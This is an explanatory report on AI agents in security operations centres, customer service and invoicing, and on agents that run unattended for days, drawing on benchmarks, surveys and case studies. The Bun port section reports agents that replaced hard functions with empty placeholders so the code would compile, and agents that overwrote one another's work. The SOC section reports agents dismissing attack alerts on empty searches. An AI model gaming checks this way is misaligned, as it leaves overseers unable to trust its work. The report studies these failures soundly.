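The hidden folder and the open sessions come from a real case that Sophos describes. Attackers phished several employees, used inbox rules to hide their activity, and returned nearly a week later through a stolen session that was still valid because the company had delayed its clean-up. An agent that picks the right account but doesn't end that account's sessions may leave the intruder logged in.

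An agent also depends on logs more than a playbook does, because a playbook reads only the fields its designers chose, while an agent may look for records that don't exist. In Sophos's cases, missing logs were the second most common weakness, after missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password). Some firewalls kept records for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours, so an agent couldn't use them to compare tonight's traffic with last month's.

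### ALERT-BENCH: what happens when a search finds nothing

Empty search results are dangerous when agents investigate alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test called ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working log-search system. In each trial, an agent received one alert and search tools for finding related alerts, following a user or an address through the records, counting events and finding unusual spikes. It then had to dismiss or escalate the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

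The researchers tried five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), and the worst missed 70.2%.

The transcripts help to explain this. Agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. ReAct, a design in which each result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Four of the five designs also found less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a closed alert may never be checked again.

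Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system to counter these habits. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third agent decides, or sends the case back for more evidence. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search has been thorough enough.

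In one case, a user's email account logged in seven times in three minutes. The first agent classed this as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The second agent objected that the records contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the internal network, which fits an email program reconnecting. The third agent correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and about 95% of those were real attacks. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 US cents.

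These results are good, but the set of alerts was rather odd. Two detection rules, both for errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have relied on that playbook in advance, since web errors are often harmless. But the test shows little about how well AIDA handles subtler attacks. AIDA missed all three alerts from one of the rarer attack stages and one of the two from another, though these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

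The debate between agents may also matter less than it appears to. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system while processing less than a fifth as much text. This suggests that most of the improvement in catching attacks came from how the first agent gathers evidence. Adding the other two agents did reduce false alarms from five to one, which a SOC might well consider worth the extra processing.

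AIDA also performed well on a second recorded attack, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts and raising two false alarms. It missed the other alert after a search returned only the original alert, so the old weakness had not fully disappeared. Results also depended on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, did as well as GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B found only 9% of the attacks. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a commercial product from the 40% or the 3%. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

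### REFINE: learning from a real SOC's decisions

What counts as harmless varies between companies. A tool that signals an intrusion at a bank may be part of the daily routine at a software firm. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, describe a method, developed mainly at the Chinese technology company Baidu, for teaching an agent a particular SOC's standards:

1. A language model studies 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them, then writes a set of triage instructions.
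2. An agent follows the instructions on some of these alerts. A model examines the mistakes and revises the text, and the process repeats.
3. The software accepts a final version only if the agent misses none of the threats among the 100 alerts. If several versions qualify, it picks the most accurate.
4. If no version qualifies, the alerts go to people as before.

The researchers used recorded alerts from a large company's working SOC and tested the final instructions on 150 later alerts of each of four types. They used only open models because the alert data could not leave the company. The results below are averages over three runs, and the last column is derived from the published accuracy and detection rates.

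| Type of alert | Threats among 150 alerts | Threats caught | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a machine | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Theft of Windows login credentials | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The agent caught every threat among the phishing and stolen-credential alerts, but its caution left more than half of the harmless ones for people to handle. On new alerts about suspicious programs, it missed about 12 of 60 threats, even though it had missed none in the earlier set with the accepted instructions. Chen and colleagues propose having people check a sample of the closed alerts and rewriting the instructions whenever a missed threat turns up, but by then an intruder may have had hours or days to act.

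The "threats" in REFINE are also whatever the SOC's analysts chose to escalate. There was no independent check on their judgments, so if they wrongly dismissed an attack, an agent that also dismissed it would be marked correct. A result of 100% therefore means that the agent escalated everything the analysts did. ALERT-BENCH has independent labels, but its mix of alerts is artificial, whereas REFINE uses real alerts.

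### Ten real attacks among 10,000 alerts

Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH and between 3% and 44% in REFINE's later tests. They are much rarer in an ordinary SOC, so the same error rate has different consequences there.

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks (one alert per attack, for simplicity). Its agent escalates 95% of the real alerts and mistakenly escalates 5% of the harmless ones.

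- Real attacks escalated: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms escalated: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5 a day
- Share of escalations that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 499.5) = 1.9%

The agent removes 95% of the queue, leaving analysts about 509 cases a day, of which about 500 are false alarms. At 75 minutes per case, these would take 636 hours, or about 80 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The agent also dismisses one real attack every two days on average.

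| Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Escalations a day | Escalations that are false | One missed attack every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 509 | 98% | 2 days |
| 99% | 5% | 509 | 98% | 10 days |
| 95% | 1% | 109 | 91% | 2 days |
| 96.9% | 1.17% (AIDA's rates in ALERT-BENCH) | 127 | 92% | 3 days |

The workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, because attacks are so rare that catching more of them makes little difference. AIDA's rates would reduce the workload to about 20 analysts if they held in a real SOC, but nobody has shown that they would.

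Ten thousand alerts a day is a lot, since only about a quarter of the organisations in Prophet Security's survey get more than 500. At 100 alerts a day, with the same proportions and the original error rates, the analysts would receive five escalations a day, which one analyst could handle, and the agent would miss an attack about every 200 days. A real attack also tends to set off several alerts, so the agent could miss one and still catch the attack. That helps only if the agent doesn't make the same mistake each time, and in ALERT-BENCH all five of the ordinary designs missed the same 26 attack alerts.

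### When the agent also contains the attack

A false escalation wastes an analyst's time. If the agent in the example disabled an account or disconnected a machine every time it would otherwise escalate, it would cut off about 500 users and machines a day by mistake. If alerts were spread evenly over the day, about 170 of these errors would happen between midnight and 8 a.m. Some employees would be locked out when they arrived in the morning, and an overnight payroll run might have stopped halfway. In return, the agent would act on nine or ten real attacks within seconds, well before the average intruder reaches a second machine.

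No company would accept that trade. A company could instead set a much stricter standard for containment than for escalation. Suppose one in 10,000 harmless alerts and six in ten real attacks meet the stricter standard. Each day, the agent would then stop six attacks by itself, make about one wrongful disconnection, and triage the rest as usual. These numbers are invented, but they show why a SOC needs to measure the two decisions separately. Neither ALERT-BENCH nor REFINE tested containment.

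The right standard also depends on the action. Locking a laptop at 3 a.m. does little harm if its owner is asleep and somebody can unlock it by nine. Disconnecting the database that takes a retailer's orders may do more harm than the attack would have. An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic lockout could also set it off deliberately to keep the defenders out of their own systems.

Some providers keep a person between the investigation and the response. Foresite promises in *As Enterprises Rush to Autonomous Security* (2026) that a named analyst will review and authorise every autonomous investigation before any response. But the same press release advertises automated responses in under 15 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read an investigation. Perhaps the fastest responses are minor ones that skip the review, since Foresite elsewhere limits its promise to high-impact actions.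 If an analyst is on duty, an approval that takes ten minutes would still be shorter than the average breakout time.

### How many SOCs use agents

In November 2026 Strike48, a start-up that sells AI agents for SOCs, published a survey of 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, all at organisations with at least 200 employees. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May.

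The rise is probably real, but the two surveys can't establish its size. In May the company questioned only 100 people, a narrower group that Strike48 (2026) describes as heads of security, their deputies and security directors. The wording also differed. Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) gives the 36% as organisations with agents in production "for a single use case". In November 49% of respondents had agents in several uses, which leaves 25% with just one. If that wording is taken literally, the comparable share fell from 36% to 25%. Strike48 more likely meant at least one use, but "deployed" in November may also have included trials that "in production" would exclude.

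Other surveys from the same year produced very different numbers. In October, the security company Flashpoint found that 25% of security teams were actively using agents for defence and another 20% were running closed pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Foresite's press release cites a figure of 52% from the research firm Omdia. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools of some kind but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. An analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot would count towards the 79%, which may explain part of the gap. Somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of SOCs probably used agents by late 2026, with the lower half of that range more believable for routine work.

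Fewer let the agents act freely. In Strike48's November survey, 30% allowed high or full autonomy and 23% let agents act within set boundaries. The remaining 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. In an undated survey by Darktrace, another vendor, only 14% allowed AI to take some corrective actions independently. Darktrace also found that executives were more likely than other staff to believe their AI could do this. Strike48 surveyed leaders, so its 30% may be too high.

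Strike48 asked what agents would need before leaders trusted them with more autonomy. Among respondents, 57% chose proven accuracy in their own environment over time, 46% chose technical limits that an agent cannot exceed, and 40% chose a reliable way to undo any action. The ability to undo actions matters most at night, when a mistaken lockout could otherwise last until somebody arrives.

Agents have not yet taken over most of the work. ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* describes a 2026 survey by the network security vendor ExtraHop, in which 68% of threat detections still needed a person to resolve them. Almost half of the organisations identified ransomware only after data theft had begun, compared with less than a third in 2025. Detection seems to have slowed in a year when many SOCs were buying agents, though attackers who use valid accounts are also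 harder to spot.

SOCs that adopt agents mostly say they are moving their first-level analysts, who triage alerts, to other work. In the November survey, 42% of respondents were retraining them to supervise agents and 38% were moving them into investigation. About half were hiring people with new skills, such as building automated detection, and 30% were adding entry-level analysts. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, since the total is well over 100%. The percentages are also of organisations, not jobs, so a SOC that retrained two of its ten first-level analysts and let the other eight leave could truthfully say it was retraining them. The two who stayed might also lose practice in the basic work through which earlier analysts learned their trade.

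## Offices since 2023: customer service, short tasks and the share of firms using agents

Customer service was among the first kinds of office work that companies handed to AI at all hours, partly because a wrong answer about a late parcel usually costs a company far less than a missed intruder.

### Klarna's assistant and the return of human staff

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. After one month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their enquiries in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

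Klarna's assistant worked around the clock in 23 markets and more than 35 languages. Filling one post for a whole week takes more than four full-time workers, so keeping one person on duty in each of 35 languages would take about 150 people, many of whom would have little to do at night. Software avoids that staffing cost, but Klarna's figures don't include how many of the conversations took place at night.

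The comparison with 700 workers is hard to check. It implies that each worker would handle about 3,300 conversations per month, or one every three minutes of working time. People can do that if they handle several chats at once or if many of the questions are trivial. OpenAI says the assistant can manage refunds and returns, which is more than a simple chatbot can do, but in a large share of the 2.3 million conversations it may only have had to answer a question.

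Fortune (2024) reported that AI had changed Klarna's hiring in a way that was bad for everyone except engineers. Klarna later turned back towards human staff. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that the company had first laid off workers and paused hiring, and quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who thought it had "overpivoted" on AI. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in mid-2025 that people would provide a VIP service while AI handled the easy questions. Klarna also tested a pool of workers, recruited from its own customers, who could log in when demand rose. Such a pool could cover busy evenings without a permanent night shift if enough people wanted to work then.

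Klarna kept the assistant, however. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. The staff figure is only 22% higher than the 700 Klarna had claimed 21 months earlier, after the assistant's first month. The assistant seems to have taken over the easy questions almost at once and the rest much more slowly. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) still describes a mix of AI and human agents in June 2026.

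In February 2026 Klarna reported that its total headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022, and it credited AI with higher productivity. The figure covers all employees and counts from more than a year before Klarna introduced its AI assistant, so it doesn't show how many customer service jobs the assistant replaced.

Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), published in November, announces a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that will go beyond answering questions about purchases to find products and buy them for customers. The assistant opened with a waiting list, so it is too early to count it as a deployment.

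### Salesforce's smaller support team

Salesforce, an American business software company, sells an agent product called Agentforce and uses it for its own customer support. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. The company said it had stopped filling some support vacancies and had moved hundreds of employees into other work, such as sales and professional services.

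The difference of 4,000 is therefore not a count of dismissals, although "hundreds" of transfers would account for only part of it. Benioff also had a commercial interest in the figure, because a smaller support team helped advertise the product he was selling. The figure is from 2025 and may not match Salesforce's staffing in late 2026.

### A test with 150 customer support tasks

Klarna said its assistant matched human staff on customer satisfaction. But customers can be satisfied with wrong answers, so tests with known answers are useful too. For *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with customers, orders and support tickets. People with customer support experience wrote 150 tasks, which ranged from counting July's refunds to working out why the parts in an order were incompatible. The AI models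 had to finish each task without help, and another model marked the results against criteria that people had written.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks in December 2025. Weaker models often used the wrong tool or put the right information in the wrong field. Stronger models mostly used the tools well but made errors of common sense. In one task, a customer asked for a better graphics card and added that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim". She was identifying herself, but GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name. An unattended agent with permission to edit accounts could have made that change at night without anyone noticing.

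Another failure resembles those of the security agents that dismissed alerts after empty searches. Several models searched for cards by "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled the brand as one word, and told the customer that the shop didn't stock them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched by product name instead.

The 40% figure may help explain why a company might automate two-thirds of its chats quickly and still need people for the others. It isn't an estimate of how often Klarna's assistant fails, because the test included many tasks harder than a typical question about a late payment, and developers have released stronger models since.

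### One invoice, from email to payment

Customers using chat want an immediate answer, but a supplier's invoice may not be due for a month. Back-office agents can therefore work overnight and leave risky decisions until morning.

Suppose a fictitious online shop orders 1,000 cardboard boxes at 42p each. At eleven at night the supplier emails an invoice for £420, and an agent picks it up:

1. **Reading.** The agent extracts the supplier's name, the order number, the quantity, the price and the bank details from the attached document.
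2. **Matching.** It compares the invoice with the shop's order and the warehouse's delivery record. The price is right, but the warehouse has recorded only 960 boxes, for which the shop would owe £403.20.
3. **Resolving the mismatch or escalating it.** A simple script would stop at the £16.80 difference. The agent looks for other deliveries and finds 40 boxes that arrived two days later, which somebody recorded under a mistyped order number. If it found nothing, it would draft a question to the supplier and pass the case to a clerk.
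4. **Posting.** The agent enters £420 in the accounts as money owed and adds it to the next batch of payments.

Firms commonly keep a person at three points in this process. A clerk handles mismatches that the agent can't explain or that exceed a set amount. Somebody also checks any change to a supplier's bank details, preferably by telephoning a number already on file. A thief who has broken into a mailbox can send an invoice that is correct except for the bank account, and matching it against the order and the delivery won't expose the fraud. A manager then approves the batch before money leaves the bank. Accounts departments separated recording bills from releasing payments long before they had AI.

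These checks can still miss a plausible mistake at the third step. If the 40 boxes belonged to another order, the shop would pay for boxes it never received, and its accounts would look correct. A clerk who sees only the cases that the agent escalates will never see this one. According to a *Financial Times* column in The Irish Times, agents in general often go wrong without warning, where other software would crash or show an error message. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed deal with this by having a second model score the agent's confidence. Experts then review the low-scoring cases and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

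The shop loses nothing by waiting until nine in the morning for approval. Deloitte reports that Toyota plans similar overnight preparation, with agents identifying delayed vehicle shipments and drafting emails about them before the responsible employee arrives.

### What "Measuring Agents in Production" found

The invoice agent follows a structured workflow, like 16 of the 20 agents that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews. An AI agent for insurance in the study always checks a patient's coverage first, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely. It migrated software to newer versions in an isolated copy of the system, where automatic tests checked its work.

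Alongside the interviews, the researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so questions often had fewer than 86 answers. Their best-known result, that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, represents about 41 of 60 answers. Even if those 60 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

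The researchers recruited respondents through an agent conference, a meetup, an online course and social media rather than at random, so they mostly reached people with a strong interest in agents. They also set out to study successful systems, which suits research into how teams got agents into use. But the study can't show that short runs make success more likely, because projects that failed may have kept their runs short too.

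The step count is also an unreliable measure of supervision. Respondents reported how many steps an agent took before "user intervention", and 40% of the deployed agents mainly served external customers. If an agent looks up an order, replies and waits for the customer to write again, a respondent could reasonably have counted the customer's next message as an intervention. But the customer isn't supervising the agent for the company and can't see whether it has changed the wrong record.

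The interviews give better evidence of how companies limit the damage. Six teams let their agents read information but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in computer systems and proposes repairs, which engineers carry out. Three teams ran agents in isolated or simulated environments. Another team gave its agent only a restricted set of tools that hid the details of the live system.

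Reliability was the main reason for this caution. Of the respondents who ranked their difficulties, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, and only 3% put governance first. Errors could also go unnoticed for a long time. The insurance team, for instance, learned about some mistakes only when they led to financial losses or delayed a patient's approval. Of those who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% had people check the results. Upgrading to a newer model did not always help, because it could break an agent that a team had carefully adjusted to the old model.

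Ritchie and colleagues argue that the ten-step limit reflects real weaknesses in the models. Pan and colleagues put more weight on deliberate choice, noting that prototypes in their survey ran for more steps than deployed agents. The two explanations are compatible, because a team that doesn't trust a model on long tasks has a good reason to keep its tasks short. Better models would remove some of the weaknesses, and by 2026 some agents were running for days, but Pan and colleagues expect that many companies may keep people involved as a permanent part of the design.

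### Why one survey finds 22% and another 40%

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on which firms a survey covers and what it counts as use. In July 2026 a US Census Bureau survey found that 22% of American firms were using AI of any kind. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

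The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, so a hairdresser with four employees counts as much as Walmart. McKinsey surveys individuals, 36% of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey weighted responses from 97 countries by each country's share of the world economy. The Census figure is a better guide to American business as a whole, and McKinsey's results are a better guide to the kind of company that hires consultants.

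Neither figure measures the use of agents. McKinsey asked about agents separately and defined them as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves.

| Survey | Organisations | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, July 2026 | American firms of all sizes | Any use of AI | 22% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Revenue of $1 billion or more | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% |
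| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Revenue below $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 22% |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Organisations in its technology survey | Agents in production | 11% |

The two figures of 22% are unrelated. McKinsey's "smaller" organisations include companies with revenues of hundreds of millions of dollars. Every firm that uses agents is also using AI, so the Census result implies that at most about 22% of American firms were using agents, not counting firms that didn't realise their software contained AI.

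"Scaling" is also vague. An organisation counts as scaling agents if it has moved beyond experiments and pilots, even in just one department. The Irish Times column overstates this by describing agents as "used widely" in 40% of large companies. IDM reports that only 12% of all respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, the most common function, followed by 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and, further down, 3% in manufacturing.

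### Are most firms still only reading and summarising?

Among large companies in McKinsey's survey, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, the best evidence that adoption is speeding up. Most of that growth seems to have come from companies already trying agents, because the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This is more persuasive than general enthusiasm because it reflects a specific purchasing decision.

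Youssef Rizk, whose company Windfall helps businesses adopt AI, sees much less change. At a forum covered by EnterpriseAM, he said his clients mostly used AI to summarise, translate and retrieve information, and had yet to let it act on what it found. This is one person's impression, and companies that need his help may be behind others. But it fits the McKinsey survey, in which chatbots had reached the scaling stage at 47% of respondents' organisations and agents at only about 20%. Among smaller organisations, the share scaling agents hardly changed in a year.

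Some of the agents in these surveys may be existing automation that vendors have renamed, a practice Deloitte warns of as "agent washing". For example, a company that bought an invoice script in 2022 might report in good faith that it was using an agent in 2026 if the supplier had renamed the product without changing how it worked.

The share of McKinsey's respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI stayed at 37% even as the number of agents grew, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. The question covered every kind of AI, and new systems can take time to raise profits, so the result doesn't show that agents are useless. It does weaken the claim that large companies are expanding their use of agents because they have already seen the profits. About one in five respondents said their organisations had limited their use of AI because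 of what it cost to run.

Rizk's description probably still fits most firms, even though agent use has grown at large companies. A bank with one invoice agent and 10,000 employees who use a chatbot to summarise documents would count towards McKinsey's 40%, but most of its AI use would match Rizk's description.

Klivvr, an Egyptian credit company whose chief executive spoke at the same forum, is at both stages at once. Its customer service agent answered more than 40,000 enquiries in a month, but people still approve important decisions about lending and debt collection. The company is testing agents against its own teams before giving the agents more freedom. Rizk also recommends measuring how well the existing process works, then finding out whether the agent does better. When Pan and colleagues asked builders whether they had compared their agent with an alternative that didn't use one,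 only 39% of those who answered said they had.

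## 2026: agents that run for days or start on a schedule

In 2025, most deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. In 2026, an advertising group reported coding runs of up to 48 hours, and one engineer used agents to rewrite a large program in 11 days. OpenAI and Microsoft launched office agents that keep working after the user stops paying attention. Part of this change comes from better models, but an agent also needs fairly ordinary software and permissions to keep running by itself.

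### What keeps an agent going

Suppose a manager at an online shop asks an agent at six on a Friday evening to compare 3,000 product pages with the suppliers' specifications and have corrections ready by Monday. She then shuts her laptop and goes home.

If the agent runs on that laptop, it probably stops there. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to run scheduled tasks in the cloud if the tasks need only connected services, and to leave the computer and the desktop app on if the tasks need local files. According to OpenAI's release notes, its coding agent, Codex, can keep working on a Mac after the user locks the screen, unless an administrator turns this off.

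The agent also needs notes, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a weekend of lookups and results may not fit. The software saves the plan, the decisions so far and the list of unfinished pages, and gives the model what it needs for the next round. If the notes leave out that one supplier gives its sizes in inches, the agent may undo Saturday's corrections on Sunday.

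The agent also needs standing permission to use the shop's accounts, because the manager isn't there to type a password. Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can use saved passwords to sign in to websites without exposing them to the model, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Microsoft gives each of its Scout agents a separate identity in the customer's staff directory, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* (2026). This lets the company tell whether the agent or the manager took an action, such as changing a price, which would be unclear if they shared a login.

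The shop could also have a second agent check each correction against the specification before the first agent saves it. Without this check, nobody would catch Friday night's mistakes until Monday.

### Timers and events

The manager started this job herself, but next Friday a timer or the arrival of a new specification could start it. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes how to set up a task that starts in response to an event. The user says what should happen and when, then reviews a trigger, a condition and a prompt. For the shop, the trigger might be a new email, and the condition might be that it comes from the cardboard-box supplier. The prompt might tell ChatGPT to compare the attached invoice with the order. ChatGPT can respond to Gmail messages, posts in Slack channels where someone has added it, and activity around proposed code changes on GitHub.

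Agents that start on a timer are easier to supervise than agents triggered by events, such as incoming emails. A manager can schedule a daily task for nine in the morning, when she is at her desk, but an email can arrive at 3 a.m. Someone outside the company may also control when and how often an event-triggered agent runs by sending messages. Accepting only known senders helps, but it doesn't stop a thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox.

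OpenAI's free and Go accounts do not include tasks that start in response to an event. On its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, an administrator must allow these tasks before members can create any. OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams build and share, can run on a schedule or respond to requests in Slack while the user is away. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes them as a research preview.

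### Dots, Scout and their rivals

OpenAI presented its always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The live demonstration went wrong a few times, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) gives the example of a Dot that starts investigating a software bug as soon as somebody mentions it in Slack.

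When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks through its user's connected apps for useful work. OpenAI gives it read-only access at these times, so it cannot send messages or change anything. In one of the company's examples, a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, so it prepared the invoice and sent it only after the tester approved. Users can write rules about which actions need approval, but changing passwords and permanently deleting data always require explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

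A Dot may therefore spend much of the night reading and drafting while its user sleeps, which could still save her an hour in the morning. But if she gets tired of approving invoices and lets the Dot send them without her approval, it will be acting unattended.

Microsoft introduced Scout in June 2026 as the first of a category it calls Autopilots. Scout arranges meetings across time zones, prepares materials, blocks out time before deadlines and points out stalled decisions. It keeps working when the user moves on to something else. Companies can require a person to approve sensitive actions. Microsoft employees had used an early version, but at launch access was limited to a private preview and members of Microsoft's Frontier programme. The Indian Express' *Microsoft launches Scout, an AI agent that works for you* calls the download an experimental release.

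Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Google's Gemini Spark are also reported to be agents of this kind, but there is less evidence about what they do after hours. Digital Trends counts Cowork among the always-on rivals to Dots. Newmoney, a Greek business site, writes that Cowork can handle tasks after employees have left the office, but doesn't explain how.

Some companies use agents to cover holidays as well as nights. The consultancy Korn Ferry described firms whose agents handle basic correspondence and arrange meetings for absent staff, according to CBS News' *Can an AI agent cover for you while you're at the beach?*. An action that needs the absent employee's approval could wait two weeks, so a colleague needs the authority to approve it.

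### Monks and its 48-hour coding runs

Monks, the marketing and technology business of S4 Capital, lets coding agents run unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours, and says sizable projects can take several days. Most of this work is on the agency's own software. Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports that staff write the requirements before a run starts. Several agents then divide the work, test their code against the requirements and review one another's results. Until a few months earlier, developers had to write detailed instructions for how the agents should share tasks, but newer models can divide the work without them.

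Wesley ter Haar, who is responsible for AI and revenue at Monks, said that agents had worked for 36 to 48 hours "and not making mistakes". His account is decent evidence that such runs happen but weak evidence of how often they go well, because Monks has published neither a count of defects nor the share of runs that staff had to discard. Monks also sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in its agents seeming reliable.

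Agents also cost more the longer they run. Ter Haar now pays for tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) out of what used to be a salary budget, and an internal group decides which jobs need the best models and which cheaper models can do.

### The Bun port: 535,496 lines in 11 days

A better-documented case comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents converted 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

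He divided the job into about 50 workflows, which are loops that give agents one type of task until none remain:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned this into a written guide for the other agents, and he tried the method on three files.
2. Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each one, an agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections.
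3. The new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The workflow divided these among 64 agents, again with reviewers.
4. Agents worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.
5. When everything passed on all six types of machine, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and merged the code.

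The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that new code, which had compiled without errors or warnings, would free memory while another part of the program was still using it.

Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents working in the same copy of the code began setting aside or wiping out one another's changes, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Without him, they might have spent a night producing code that compiled but did very little. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify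 it, and the problem stopped within hours.

Sumner writes that Claude Code kept 64 agents running for 11 days, but elsewhere he gives 64 as the peak number. The agents saved hundreds of changes in some hours and only one in others, partly because an overloaded disk kept freezing the machine.

The finished port had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. Anthropic has shipped the port in place of the old version in Claude Code, a widely used product, since June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found supporting evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the version number of a Bun release that was not yet out. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The savings are harder to check, because that comparison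 is his own estimate and his employer sells the agents.

Anthropic has also reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform, which suggests heavy use inside the company. The count doesn't show how long each agent ran or whether an engineer was watching it.

### How small errors add up over a long run

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually finish a short task but fail a long one. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ.

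| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a run of 1,000 steps will almost never succeed. The Bun agents took far more steps, and many were wrong, as the 16,000 compiler errors show. The port succeeded because the agents could find and repair most of the errors.

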